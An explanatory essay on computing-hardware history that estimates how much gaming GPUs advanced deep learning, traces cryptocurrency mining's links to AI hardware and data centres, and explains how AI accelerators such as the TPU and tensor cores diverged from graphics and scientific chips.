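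## How much other markets changed the timing of deep learning

Gaming cards made deep learning practical for a university team in 2012. Without them, the breakthrough would have come later, but the length of the delay is hard to estimate. Published speedups support estimates from about two years to more than a decade, but the longest ones depend on comparisons with CPU programs that ran much slower than they could have. A delay of two to five years seems more plausible.

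### The hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argues that research ideas often win because they suit the available hardware and software, whether or not they are better than the alternatives. Its main example is deep learning. Hooker dates deep convolutional networks to 1982 and backpropagation to 1963, with reinventions in 1976 and 1988. Researchers combined the two in 1989, but the image-recognition successes came more than twenty years later, in 2011 and 2012.

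Hooker blames most of this gap on ordinary processors, which had a single narrow channel to memory. The neural-network chips of the period had no consumer market to pay for new versions. Software also contributed, because until the mid-1990s most AI researchers used the programming languages LISP and Prolog, which suited logical rules much better than neural networks. Deep learning finally got suitable hardware when researchers found a new use for graphics chips, an event Hooker calls a "hardware fluke".

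Hooker does not estimate how long the wait would have been without that fluke, and she warns that such counterfactuals are hard to model. She also overstates the weakness of ordinary processors when she writes that training networks with multiple layers on them "simply wasn't possible". LeCun's 1998 document-reading network had seven layers, and an ordinary processor with a good library can multiply large matrices efficiently.

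### From speedups to years

A GPU's lead, like that of the specialized chips of the 1990s, can be measured by how long ordinary processors would take to catch up. Raina and colleagues reported a 70-fold speedup for large networks in 2009. Ordinary processors would have to double in speed 6.1 times to match that, which takes 9 to 12 years at 18 to 24 months per doubling. On this estimate, they would have matched the 2008 card between 2017 and 2020. Another version of the paper's abstract gives a 55-fold speedup, which shortens the estimate by less than a year.

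Intel researchers got a much lower figure for the same model of card, the GeForce GTX 280. *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth* (Lee, Kim et al., 2010) compared the card with a four-core Intel Core i7-960 processor on 14 common calculations, using programs tuned for each chip. The card was 2.5 times as fast as the processor on average, which is 1.3 doublings, or two to three years. It was slower on two of the calculations. On matrix multiplication, the most relevant test for neural networks, the card reached 364 billion FLOP/s and the processor 94 billion, a gap of 3.9 times, or three to four years.

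### Why the speedups differ

Lee and colleagues used a processor with twice as many cores as Raina and colleagues' and almost the same clock speed, which explains a factor of about two in the difference. Most of the remaining difference comes from how well the programs used the processors.

Raina and colleagues' training method takes five matrix multiplications per batch, or about ten operations per parameter for each example. Training their largest network, with 45 million parameters, on a million examples takes about 4.5 × 10¹⁴ operations. The graphics card needed 29 minutes, or about 260 billion FLOP/s. The processor needed 35 hours, or less than 4 billion FLOP/s, although its two cores could in principle do about 50 billion. It is unclear why the processor's program ran so slowly, since it used a well-tuned matrix library. If it had matched the efficiency Lee and colleagues achieved,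 the card would have been between five and six times as fast as the two cores, instead of about 70 times.

Other comparisons exaggerated the GPU's speed advantage by using only some of the processor's cores. *How to obtain efficient GPU kernels* (2010) reported that GPUs were 25 to 30 times as fast as four processor cores, or roughly 100 to 120 times as fast as one. Comparing against one core instead of four adds two doublings, or three to four years, to the apparent delay.

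How a program handles its data can matter just as much. *Improving the speed of neural networks on CPUs* (Vanhoucke, Senior and Mao, Google) timed a speech-recognition network on one second of speech. A basic CPU program took 3.89 seconds, a tuned one took 1.36 seconds, and one that used mostly 8-bit whole numbers and small batches took 0.36 seconds. A GPU took 0.02 seconds with large batches, which was 195, 68 and 18 times faster than the three CPU programs. When the GPU processed the speech piece by piece, it took 0.49 seconds and was no longer faster than the best CPU programs. These times are for running a trained network. The 8-bit shortcut would have been less useful for training, which needs more precise numbers.

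NVIDIA disputed Intel's results. According to TechSpot, its spokesman Andy Keane objected that Intel had tested an old card after NVIDIA had released its Fermi generation. Keane also questioned whether real programs were as well tuned as Intel's. HotHardware considered this a good objection in *Intel, NVIDIA Slug It Out Over CPU vs GPU Performance*. However, Lee and colleagues left out the time to move data to and from the card, which favored the GPU.

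*Lessons learned in a decade of research software engineering GPU applications* (2020) accepts Intel's point that many early comparisons were unfair, but adds that scientists often just want to know how much faster a GPU will run the code they already have. By that standard, the large speedups were real. But they are a poor guide to what would have happened without GPUs, because researchers would have had a much stronger reason to improve their CPU code.

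### Cost per FLOP

Speed per dollar is a fairer comparison than speed per chip, because a laboratory can buy several cheap chips instead of one expensive one. Ponce, who charted Epoch AI's data on GPU prices, puts the GTX 280 at roughly 500 million FLOP/s per dollar, in 2024 money. The Core i7-960 cost about $560 when Intel released it in 2009, or roughly $820 in 2024 money. Its peak of 102 billion FLOP/s comes to about 125 million per dollar, so the GTX 280 provided about four times as many FLOP/s per dollar. Including the cost of the rest of the computer narrows the gap, but less for a machine with several cards than for a machine with one.

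The delay also depends on how quickly processors improve. Cireşan and colleagues wrote in 2010 that computing power per euro had grown 100 to 1,000 times per decade, which is a doubling every 12 to 18 months. At that pace, their own 40-fold speedup was worth five to eight years. Progress was slower in the years that followed. Epoch AI found that the price-performance of GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 doubled about every 30 months. The table shows the delay in years for each combination:

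| Lead of the gaming card | Doubling every 18 months | Every 24 months | Every 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 times (Raina and colleagues, large networks) | 9.2 | 12.3 | 15.3 |
| 40 times (Cireşan and colleagues) | 8.0 | 10.6 | 13.3 |
| 4 times (peak speed per dollar) | 3.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 2.5 times (Lee and colleagues, average) | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.3 |

Even 30 months could be too optimistic for ordinary processors. At the 8% annual improvement that Thompson and Spanuth report for 2008–2013, closing a fourfold gap would take 18 years. That rate probably understates how much processors improved for neural networks, which can use extra cores and wider arithmetic units better than most programs can.

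All these estimates remove only the gaming market. Buyers of personal computers and phones would still have paid for smaller transistors, and they contributed much more. Workstations of the late 1980s ran neural networks at about two million FLOP/s. The Core i7-960 reached 94 billion FLOP/s on matrix multiplication, a gain of about 15.5 doublings, and the GTX 280 added two more doublings.

### Deep learning without gaming cards

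Clusters of ordinary processors were the most realistic alternative to GPUs. Le and colleagues used one in 2012 to set a record on ImageNet's 20,000 categories. AlexNet needed far less computing power. If each of its two gaming cards was four times as fast as a well-programmed processor, together they did the work of about eight processors, and even if each was 70 times as fast, they replaced only 140. Many universities had clusters of that size. But researchers had to share them, while a student with two gaming cards could run experiments all day without asking anyone. Google's experience with DistBelief also suggests that dividing a network among machines would have wasted much of a cluster's computing power.

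Vanhoucke and colleagues wrote that GPUs were still rare in computing clusters because of their cost, reliability and difficulty of programming. Coates and colleagues saw adding machines and adding GPUs as two ways to build larger networks, each with its own engineering problems. After 2012, AI developers did both. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) calls the move to GPUs the apparent turning point, but finds that much of the later growth in computation came from running more machines for longer.

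Scientific demand would probably not have produced cheap parallel chips by itself. *Beyond Moore's Law* (Yazdanbakhsh, 2025) describes Anton, a 2008 computer for scientific simulation that was 500 times as fast as ordinary hardware at its task. Anton was too specialized to help neural networks, and companies that sold more flexible parallel machines to scientists struggled. Thinking Machines, which made the Connection Machine in the 1980s, went bankrupt after its US defense funding dried up. ClearSpeed, a British company, released a 192-core processor for scientific computing in 2008 but sold so few that it had to shrink. NVIDIA's investors also doubted that scientists would buy enough GPUs to justify CUDA. CUDA downloads peaked in 2009 and then fell for three years, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, but income from games let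 NVIDIA wait for demand to grow.

Search companies could have afforded the tens of millions of dollars it cost to develop a new chip. Google spent $44 million to buy the company that Hinton and his two AlexNet co-authors had formed. Developing a chip takes two to three years, according to Hooker. If Google had started one in 2012 in response to its cluster experiments, the chip could have been ready by about 2015, the year the company began using its first TPU. But without GPUs, Google might have become interested in neural networks later. Vanhoucke and colleagues attribute part of the revival of neural-network research to affordable GPUs, and Hinton's group trained a successful speech-recognition network with CUDA in 2009.

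### Labeled data and training methods

Faster chips alone would not have produced AlexNet in 2000, because no suitable collection of labeled photographs existed. Li's team planned to find pictures with Google's image search and pay students to check them, but calculated that this would take more than 18 years. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a service for hiring people online to do small tasks, cut the time to two years. Web companies therefore supplied part of the data as well as the data centers. Understanding AI concludes that even with a big enough supercomputer, LeCun could not have trained a network of AlexNet's size in the early 1990s, because he would have lacked the images.

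ImageNet alone was not enough to start the rise of deep learning either. Support vector machines, a simpler method, won its contest in 2010 and 2011, and the winning score improved only slightly between those years. Zhang and colleagues attribute the popularity of such methods in the 1990s and early 2000s largely to the amount of computation neural networks required.

A University of Waterloo lecture lists Hinton's four reasons for the long delay: labeled datasets were thousands of times too small, computers were millions of times too slow, researchers set the initial parameters badly, and they used the wrong formula for a neuron's output. The last two needed better ideas rather than better chips. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) calls Hooker's explanation "obviously" incomplete for similar reasons, and adds that opposition from a leading AI scientist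 held the field back. It still considers cheap computation and data a key condition for deep learning.

Better algorithms could also have made up for some of the missing hardware. *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015) cites a 2013 study by Grace, which found that better algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much as hardware to progress in several areas of computing. If that held for neural networks, a four-year delay would have shrunk to between two and three years. It would probably have shrunk by less, because researchers with slower computers can test fewer ideas.

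### A range of dates

Without GPUs, the delay to deep learning would have depended on who was doing the research. Google would mainly have faced higher costs, while a university team would have had to wait until CPUs improved, someone wrote better software for them, or a company offered a suitable chip. A success like AlexNet's could not have come before ImageNet's release in 2009. Without gaming cards, a similar result would probably have come between 2014 and 2017. It would have slipped to the 2020s only if researchers had kept using inefficient CPU programs and companies had stayed out of the field.

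Very few people could have predicted this order of events, and Peddie observes that the path from games to AI looks logical only in hindsight. Oh and Jung had run a neural network on a GPU in 2004, so Hooker overstates the case in calling neural-network training an "entirely unimagined" use for GPUs. But most experts did not expect it to matter much. In 2007 a mentor told Li that she had taken the idea of ImageNet "way too far". In 2009 Hinton told a thousand machine-learning researchers to buy NVIDIA's cards, then asked the company for a free one, and it refused.

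Delaying deep learning in the early 2000s would have required restricting gaming cards because of a research field that most AI experts considered a dead end. Stopping one laboratory would have achieved little, since in 2009 alone Raina and colleagues, Scherer and Behnke, and Hinton's group all trained neural networks with CUDA. Speeding up deep learning would have been much easier. Li's research budget was just enough to build ImageNet, so a funder who believed in neural networks could have paid for a similar dataset and for time on processor clusters, without changing the chip industry.

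## Cryptocurrency mining and AI hardware, 2009 to 2026

Cryptocurrency mining gave GPUs another mass market, but too late to affect the start of deep learning. Mining first had a large effect on NVIDIA's sales in 2017, five years after AlexNet. Its later connections with AI are more direct. NVIDIA's attempt to stop miners from using its gaming cards was an early test of restricting one use of a shared chip, and AI developers now rent many of the sites that miners built.

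### Proof of work and single-purpose chips

No bank keeps the accounts of a cryptocurrency such as Bitcoin, so its users need another way to agree on which payments happened. Bitcoin uses proof of work, in which computers called miners compete to add the next block of payments to a shared record. A miner combines the block with an arbitrary number and puts the result through a hash function, which turns any input into a number that looks random. If the output is below a target, the miner earns newly created coins; otherwise it tries again with a different number. If one output in a trillion is low enough, finding one takes a trillion attempts on average, but anyone can check it with a single calculation. The Bitcoin software adjusts the target so that a new block takes about ten minutes, however fast the miners become.

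A faster miner therefore takes a larger share of a fixed reward, so Bitcoin miners replaced their hardware quickly. They started with ordinary processors in 2009, and code for mining on GPUs became public in October 2010 (The Next Web, 2018). GPUs suited mining because the attempts are independent, so all of a GPU's arithmetic units can work at once. Mining also tolerates errors. Running a card at 50% above its normal speed is worthwhile even if 30% of its results are wrong, because 1.5 × 0.7 is still more than 1 (University of New Mexico, *Bitcoin Mining* lecture slides). Most of these early miners preferred AMD's cards, which had instructions that suited Bitcoin's hash function, so their purchases added little to NVIDIA's sales.

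Bitcoin's hash function is a short, fixed series of whole-number operations that needs almost no memory, so a designer can fill a chip with copies of a circuit for it and leave out everything else a GPU contains. The Chinese company Canaan released the first such chips in 2013 (CoinDesk, 2020). Canaan's Avalon machine cost less than a $2,000 FPGA miner introduced a month earlier and was 60 times as powerful, according to Gizmodo's *Digital Drills*. GPUs soon could not compete. By an estimate in the New Mexico slides, 100 good graphics cards would take about 173 years to find one block.

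*Bitcoin and The Age of Bespoke Silicon* (Taylor, 2013) describes how early Bitcoin users organized and financed the Bitcoin chip industry themselves. They had a calculation that never changed and customers who earned money from every gain in speed, both of which the makers of neural-network chips had lacked in the 1990s. By 2017, whole data centers ran on Bitcoin chips (Taylor, 2017). These chips are useless for AI because they can only calculate hashes.

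### Why Ethereum miners kept using GPUs

The designers of Ethereum, a cryptocurrency launched in 2015, wanted to prevent single-purpose chips from dominating mining. The Ethereum improvement proposal *EIP-1057* describes two ways to do this. One is to require calculations so varied that only a general-purpose processor can do them well. The other, which Ethereum's designers chose, is to make each mining attempt depend on reading a lot of memory.

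Ethereum's mining algorithm, Ethash, uses a table of pseudo-random data several gigabytes in size. Each attempt makes 64 reads from unpredictable places in the table (Xilinx's *Ethash Kernel*), and each read fetches 128 bytes (CoinCalculators' *Ethash Algorithm*), for a total of 8,192 bytes. The memory of NVIDIA's GeForce RTX 3060, a gaming card released in 2021, can supply 360 gigabytes per second, so the card cannot make more than about 44 million attempts per second, even with unlimited arithmetic units. A specially designed chip would need equally fast memory, which its maker would have to buy from the same suppliers. Companies sold Ethereum mining chips from 2018, but the chips had only a small advantage over GPUs, which remained in wide use.

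GPU mining of Ethereum ended with the Merge, which *Dagger-Hashimoto*, a page on Ethereum's website, dates to September 15, 2022. The Merge switched Ethereum to proof of stake, in which people who deposit coins as security approve the blocks. Shortly before, Ethereum's miners were making about 900 trillion attempts per second, the equivalent of 20 million RTX 3060s. Mining smaller cryptocurrencies could not pay for that much hardware, and many miners sold their cards.

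Few of these cards were suitable for training large AI models. Miners often attached six or more cards to one cheap processor through very slow connections, since mining transfers almost no data. Gaming cards also had too little memory for large models. Their main value to AI was probably as cheap secondhand hardware for students and hobbyists.

### Extra revenue and higher prices

The amount NVIDIA earned from miners is uncertain because miners and gamers bought the same cards, usually through shops. *In the Matter of NVIDIA Corporation* (2022), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, states that mining had no meaningful effect on demand for the company's GPUs before its 2018 fiscal year, which began in January 2017. Mining then became a "significant factor" in the growth of gaming revenue, which rose 52% year on year in one quarter and 25% in the next, a combined increase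 of about $720 million. Without admitting or denying the findings, NVIDIA paid a $5.5 million penalty for not telling investors about mining's role.

NVIDIA attributed $602 million of its revenue from May 2017 to July 2018 to mining. The investment bank RBC Capital Markets estimated $1.95 billion. NVIDIA's total revenue in those five quarters was about $14 billion, so mining contributed between 4% and 14%. RBC's figure is probably closer, since NVIDIA's mainly covers products sold specifically for mining.

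Estimates for the second boom vary even more. NVIDIA sold $550 million of mining-only cards in the fiscal year that ended in January 2022, or 2% of its revenue. Jon Peddie Research estimated that miners and speculators bought about 700,000 gaming cards, worth about $500 million, in the first quarter of 2021 alone. The consultancy Bitpro estimated that Ethereum miners spent about $15 billion on GPUs from 2020 to mid-2022. That total includes AMD's cards and resellers' large markups during the shortage, so NVIDIA received much less.

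TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced chips, including many of NVIDIA's, also made money from Bitcoin's single-purpose chips. It told investors that it had earned $350 million to $400 million from mining in the third quarter of 2017, a little under 5% of its revenue. Phones were a far larger and steadier source of orders.

Some of this mining income presumably helped pay for later AI chips, but it arrived after the most important decisions. NVIDIA announced the V100, which had special circuits for neural networks, in May 2017, so it must have started designing the chip well before the mining boom. Mining income was also unreliable. NVIDIA's gaming revenue fell 45% in the quarter that ended in January 2019, partly because shops still had cards they had ordered for miners.

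Cryptocurrency mining booms caused GPU shortages that hurt researchers. In early 2018, radio astronomers at the University of California, Berkeley, told the BBC that the price of the GPUs they needed had doubled, from about $500 to $1,000. Students and small AI laboratories bought the same kind of card. Large AI companies were less affected because they mostly used data-center GPUs, which were too expensive for miners. Mining therefore probably slowed small research groups in 2018 and 2021 and added modestly to the budgets for developing the chips that large companies used.

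### NVIDIA's hash-rate limiter

NVIDIA first tried to steer miners away from gaming cards in 2017, but miners kept buying them. According to the SEC, the company marketed a line of mining processors to large mining operations, partly to protect the supply of gaming cards.

In February 2021 NVIDIA announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* that the RTX 3060's driver, the software that operates the card, would detect Ethereum's mining algorithm and cut its speed by about half. Games would run as before. NVIDIA also introduced the CMP, a mining card with no display outputs. It said the CMP would not reduce the supply of gaming cards because it used chips that did not meet the standard for them.

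The mining limit on the GeForce RTX 3060 failed within weeks. An NVIDIA spokesman had said that it relied on a secure check between the driver, the chip and the card's built-in software. But in March NVIDIA published a driver for developers containing internal code that removed the limit in some configurations. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated* reports the company's admission. NVIDIA withdrew the driver, but other websites had already copied it.

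In May 2021, NVIDIA began selling revised versions of the RTX 3060 and several faster cards with a stronger limiter on mining speed, under the label "Lite Hash Rate." Independent developers recovered about 70% of the lost speed within months and all of it by May 2022. After the Merge, NVIDIA released a driver without the limit.

Even a perfect limiter might not have kept miners away. Halving a card's mining speed halves its income, but if the price of ether, Ethereum's currency, then doubles and nothing else changes, the income returns to its original level. Ether more than doubled in price between late February and May 2021. Gaming cards became easy to buy again only in 2022, when ether's price fell. The limiter may still have eased the shortage, since a half-speed card was worth less to a miner than an unrestricted one, but there is no good estimate of how many more cards reached gamers.

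For a while, NVIDIA slowed Ethereum mining without slowing games. It could do this because Ethash, the mining algorithm, was a single published algorithm with an unusual pattern of memory use. AI has no such distinctive pattern. Scientific programs also rely on matrix multiplication, and the RTX 3060 uses a neural network to sharpen game images, so a driver that slowed all neural networks would impair a feature NVIDIA advertised to gamers. AI developers can also change their programs to avoid detection, whereas Ethereum miners had to follow Ethash exactly.

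In other respects, AI would be easier to restrict than mining. Miners were numerous and anonymous, and NVIDIA could not track which cards they bought. Only a few companies can afford the thousands of data-center chips, connected by fast links, that the largest AI models need, so a government could restrict sales or inspect sites as well as limit what a chip can do. A miner could make up for a half-speed card by adding a second one, but an AI developer would also have to connect the added chips. However, the government would face more determined opponents, because a frontier AI developer has far more to gain from defeating a limit than a miner with a few gaming cards.

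NVIDIA had only hindered Ethereum mining. A change to Ethereum's own rules stopped it, but no comparable rule change could end the demand for AI.

### CoreWeave

CoreWeave, now one of the largest companies that rent out GPUs for AI, began in 2017 as a mining company called Atlantic Crypto. It mined Ethereum with NVIDIA GPUs and started offering them for other work in 2019. By early 2022 it also had data-center GPUs, and the research group EleutherAI had used 96 of them to train GPT-NeoX-20B, a language model with 20 billion parameters.

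CoreWeave's 2025 prospectus shows that its mining business was small. Ethereum mining earned $9.7 million in 2022, 61% of the company's $15.8 million revenue, according to The Block's *CoreWeave previously mined Ethereum* (2025). Revenue rose to $229 million in 2023 and $1.9 billion in 2024. By then CoreWeave had 250,000 GPUs in 32 data centers, and Microsoft provided 62% of its revenue, according to Garfinkle's *AI startup CoreWeave files for 2025's first big tech IPO* (2025).

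Mining income could not have paid for this expansion. CoreWeave had raised more than $14.5 billion from lenders and investors, about 1,500 times what it earned from Ethereum in 2022. Mining did give its founders experience running large numbers of GPUs and an early relationship with NVIDIA, which became an investor. The Merge, two months before ChatGPT's release, also left them little reason to keep mining.

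### Bitcoin sites become AI data centers

CoreWeave needed electricity as well as GPUs, and Bitcoin miners had plenty of it. In June 2024, CoreWeave signed a 12-year contract for 200 megawatts at sites owned by Core Scientific, a Bitcoin miner. By February 2025, the two companies had expanded the contract to about 590 megawatts for $10.2 billion. CoreWeave then agreed to buy Core Scientific for about $9 billion. In *CoreWeave's $9 billion acquisition of Core Scientific provides an AI road map*, Weiss (2025) treated the plan as a model for other struggling miners. Core Scientific's shareholders rejected the sale in October 2025, and the company stayed independent. It earned $215.4 million from renting out data-center space in the third quarter of 2026, according to NewsBTC's *Core Scientific's AI Colocation Revenue Jumps to $215M as Mining Role Shrinks* (2026).

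A mining site's most valuable asset is its connection to the electricity grid, which a new developer may wait years to get. Much of the rest needs replacing before the site can be used for AI. Miners can switch off when electricity is expensive, but AI customers typically demand that a site be available 99.99% of the time, which allows 53 minutes of interruption a year. AI sites also need better cooling, backup power and several fiber connections. The investment firm VanEck estimates that converting a mining site costs $3 million to $4 million per megawatt, compared with $10 million to $12 million for building a new AI site (cited in Bizouati-Kennedy, 2026, *Bitcoin Miners Have Signed $114bn of AI Leases*).

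Spreading the value of each contract over its full term gives a rough rent for each megawatt-hour of capacity:

| Site owner and tenant | Capacity | Contract | Rent per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core Scientific and CoreWeave, 2024–2025 | 590 megawatts | $10.2 billion, 12 years | $164 |
| Cipher and Amazon, 2025 | 300 megawatts | $5.5 billion, 15 years | $140 |
| TeraWulf and Anthropic, 2026 | 401 megawatts | $19 billion, 20 years | $270 |
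| Core Scientific and AMD, 2026 | 530 megawatts | $14 billion, 15 years | $201 |

The Amazon figures come from CryptoSlate's *Bitcoin miners' real prize is power as AI reshapes mining*. The contracts may not all measure capacity the same way, and rents often rise over time, so small differences mean little.

Bitcoin mining can earn about as much as renting to AI tenants. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Miners Unplug 23% as AI Revenue Surges 52%* (2026) estimates that the newest mining machines earn about $179 per megawatt-hour, while AI tenants bring in a median of about $175. An older model, the S21 Pro, earns $113. Rent is more attractive mainly because tenants commit for years and often pay for the electricity too, while mining income changes daily. In July 2026 Bitcoin traded near $65,000, about half its record price of the previous October.

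Bernstein, a research firm, put the total value of these contracts at more than $90 billion in May 2026 (crypto.news' *Bitcoin miners tipped as key winners in $90b AI data center boom*) and more than $150 billion by July 23. Sandmark's *Three Bitcoin Miners Control Two-Thirds of Sector's AI Deals* (2026) reports that the July total covered over 20 deals and 7.5 gigawatts of power, but that miners had delivered only about 600 megawatts, or 12% of the contracted computing capacity. Bizouati-Kennedy's August count, which covered a different set of companies and contracts, came to $114 billion, with about a quarter of the capacity running. Both totals are now out of date, because Riot Platforms' contracts grew from $0.6 billion in Bernstein's July figures to $38 billion by November, according to NewsBTC's *Riot Sells More Than 20,000 Bitcoin as AI Data-Centre Contracts Reach $38B* (2026).

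Riot sold 20,264 bitcoin for about $1.5 billion in the first nine months of 2026, mainly to build data centers. This is a clearer case of mining paying for AI than NVIDIA's card sales to miners were. TeraWulf earned about 83% of its third-quarter revenue from data-center leases (EconoTimes' *TeraWulf Revenue Climbs 50.7% as HPC Leasing Reaches 83% of Sales* (2026)) and plans to stop mining by 2028.

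AI is now displacing some mining. The computing power behind Bitcoin fell by about 17% between its peak in October 2025 and August 2026, although low prices also drove miners to switch off machines. The two industries use different chips but compete for the same electricity, so a limit on AI data centers could leave more of it for mining. Limits on new construction alone might affect AI less than policymakers expect. In July 2026 New York's governor put a one-year pause on permits for new data centers above 50 megawatts, and Bernstein argues that such opposition makes sites that already have power more valuable.

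## AI processors separate from graphics and scientific processors, 2015 to 2026

The AI chips moving into former mining sites are quite different from the gaming cards that trained AlexNet. Since 2015, chip designers have added matrix multiplication circuits, shorter number formats, and faster memory and links for neural networks. At least one recent AI chip has also lost most of the 64-bit speed that scientists once asked NVIDIA for. But the same factories can still make AI accelerators, gaming cards and scientific processors.

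### Google's first TPU

Google considered building a chip for neural networks as early as 2006, but decided that spare capacity in its data centers could do the work almost for free. It changed its mind in 2013, after calculating that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, speech recognition alone would require it to double its data centers (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017, *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*). Google bought GPUs for training and began designing its own chip, the TPU, for inference (running a trained model).

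The team designed, tested and installed the TPU in 15 months, rather than the two to three years that Hooker considers usual. To save time, they put it on a card that fits into a disk slot in Google's existing servers (Sato and Young, 2017, *An in-depth look at Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU)*). Google also avoided the problem that had ended the neural-network chips of the 1990s, because it was its own customer and ordinary processors were now improving slowly. In Thompson and Spanuth's model, slower improvement in ordinary processors greatly reduces the number of chips needed to break even.

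Reading numbers from a large on-chip memory takes much more power than multiplying them, so the TPU reads each number once and uses it many times. Its main part is a systolic array, the arrangement Siemens had used in the MA-16. The array is a 256-by-256 grid of units, each of which multiplies two 8-bit whole numbers and adds the result to a running sum.

A grid of two rows and two columns works the same way. Suppose a layer has two inputs, 10 and 7, and two outputs. The top row of the grid holds the parameters 2 and 3, and the bottom row holds 4 and 5.

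1. The 10 enters the top-left unit, which multiplies it by 2. The unit passes the 10 to the right and the result, 20, downwards.
2. The top-right unit multiplies the 10 by 3 and passes 30 downwards. Meanwhile, the 7 enters the bottom-left unit, which multiplies it by 4 and adds the 20 from above. The first output is 48.
3. The 7 moves to the bottom-right unit, which multiplies it by 5 and adds the 30 from above. The second output is 65.

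The TPU's grid uses each input 256 times, compared with twice in the small grid. In every clock cycle, the TPU reads 256 numbers and performs 65,536 multiplications. The inputs for the next example follow one step behind, so the units stay busy. At 700 million cycles per second, the chip can perform 92 trillion operations per second, counting multiplications and additions separately. The control circuitry takes up only 2% of the chip.

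### How much faster the TPU was

Jouppi and colleagues timed six programs that represented 95% of the neural-network inference in Google's data centers. On average, weighted by each program's use, the TPU was 29 times as fast as an Intel server processor and 15 times as fast as one of the two GPU chips on NVIDIA's K80 card. Its speed relative to the GPU ranged from no faster on one program to 60 times as fast on another. A server with TPUs also did 14 to 16 times as much work per watt as one with K80s.

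Google's need for quick answers accounts for part of this lead. One program had to respond within 7 milliseconds. Under that limit, the TPU handled 225,000 requests per second and the GPU about 13,500, a ratio of 17. Without the limit, the ratio was less than 8. GPUs work best on large batches of requests, but users would have had to wait for a batch to fill. The comparison also left out NVIDIA's newer Maxwell generation, which lacked the protection against memory errors that Google required, and the K80 ran below its highest speed.

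The TPU could do arithmetic much faster than it could fetch data. It could read only 34 gigabytes of parameters per second and had to perform about 1,350 operations per byte read to keep its grid busy, so memory speed limited four of the six programs. Google no longer needed a graphics chip for inference, but Jouppi and colleagues estimated that the K80's memory, a type developed for graphics cards, would have roughly tripled the TPU's average speed.

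The second TPU, in 2017, could also train models. It used stacked memory (HBM). Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2017* gives its memory speed as 600 gigabytes per second, about 18 times that of the first TPU.

### NVIDIA's tensor cores

NVIDIA added matrix circuits to its GPUs instead of designing a separate chip. According to NVIDIA (2017), the V100 has 640 of these circuits, called "tensor cores." In each clock cycle, a tensor core multiplies two four-by-four matrices and adds a third, which takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions. At 1.53 billion cycles per second, the 640 cores perform 125 trillion operations per second, eight times as many as the chip's ordinary 32-bit units.

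*A Computational Model for Tensor Core Units* (2019) describes both the TPU and the tensor core as systolic designs, with one main difference. The TPU keeps one matrix in place and can send any number of rows past it. In a tensor core, both matrices move through the units, so it works on one small block at a time.

Tensor cores multiply 16-bit floating-point numbers but can add up the products as 32-bit numbers. A 16-bit total has only 11 binary digits of precision, so above 2,048 it can represent only even whole numbers, and a program that kept adding 1 to it would get stuck at 2,048. A neural network often adds up thousands of products, so with 16-bit totals it could lose many of the smaller ones.

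The V100 still served several markets. It had 320 texture units and was faster at 64-bit calculations than any earlier NVIDIA chip.

### Why neural networks tolerate low precision

Shorter numbers can be multiplied by smaller circuits. In long multiplication, every digit of one number is multiplied by every digit of the other, so the work grows with the square of the length. A 64-bit floating-point number has 53 binary digits of precision (the remaining bits record its sign and size), so multiplying two of them takes about 23 times as many one-digit products as multiplying two 16-bit ones. Jouppi and colleagues cite an estimate that multiplying 8-bit whole numbers takes a sixth of the energy and chip area of multiplying 16-bit floating-point numbers.

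A trained neural network can usually run on 8-bit numbers because its outputs are sums of many products whose rounding errors partly cancel. If all the parameters lie between −1 and 1, eight bits divide this range into 255 steps, so rounding changes each parameter by at most about 0.004. If 256 such errors are equally likely to be positive or negative, their sum is typically about 16 times as large as one error, not 256 times. Many networks also only have to give the right answer the highest score. Sato and Young compare this to telling light rain from heavy rain without counting the drops.

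Training is more demanding, because it makes tiny changes to the parameters. ATI's 24-bit graphics cards had lost such changes in 2005, and 16-bit numbers create a further problem. The smallest positive value they can hold is about 0.00000006, so a gradient of 0.00000001 becomes zero. Engineers have found several ways around this:

- They multiply the loss by a large number such as 1,000, which makes every gradient 1,000 times larger, and divide by the same number before updating a 32-bit copy of the parameters.
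- They use Google's bfloat16 format, a 16-bit number with fewer digits of precision but about the same range of sizes as a 32-bit one.
- They round at random. *Deep Learning with Limited Numerical Precision* (2015) describes a matrix multiplier that adds a random number to each result before dropping its last digits. A result 30% of the way from one storable value to the next then rounds up 30% of the time, so small changes survive on average.

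NVIDIA's 4-bit format can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign, so small groups of numbers share a multiplier. With a multiplier of 0.01, for example, a group can cover the range from −0.06 to 0.06.

### Why simulations often need 64 bits

Simulations often subtract numbers that are nearly equal, such as the pressures at two neighboring points. If the pressures are 1,000.001 and 1,000, the difference is 0.001. With 64-bit numbers, the rounding error in this difference is less than one part in ten billion. With 32-bit numbers, it is about 2%. With 16-bit numbers, both pressures round to 1,000, so the computed difference is zero.

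Rounding errors can build up over a long simulation, whereas a neural network in training can correct them as it sees more examples. Some scientific programs need less precision, and parts of weather models run well on 32-bit numbers.

### Seven chips compared

Peak speeds in the table are in trillions of operations per second. Memory and link speeds are in terabytes per second, and link speeds count both directions. A dash means the chip has no matrix units for such short numbers.

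| Chip | 64-bit | 16-bit | 8-bit or 4-bit | Memory | Links to other chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 580 (gaming, 2010) | 0.2 | 1.6, run as 32-bit | – | 0.19 | 0.016 |
| V100 (data center, 2017) | 7.8 | 125 | – | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| H100 (data center, 2022) | 67 | 1,000 | 2,000 (8-bit) | 3.4 | 0.9 |
| B200 (Blackwell data center, 2024) | 37 | 2,250 | 9,000 (4-bit) | 8 | 1.8 |
| B300 (Blackwell data center, 2025) | 1.3 | 2,250 | 13,500 (4-bit) | 8 | 1.8 |
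| Rubin (data center, 2026) | 33 | 4,000 | 35,000 (4-bit) | 19.2 | 3 |
| RTX 5090 (gaming, 2025) | 1.6 | 210 | 1,680 (4-bit) | 1.8 | 0.13 |

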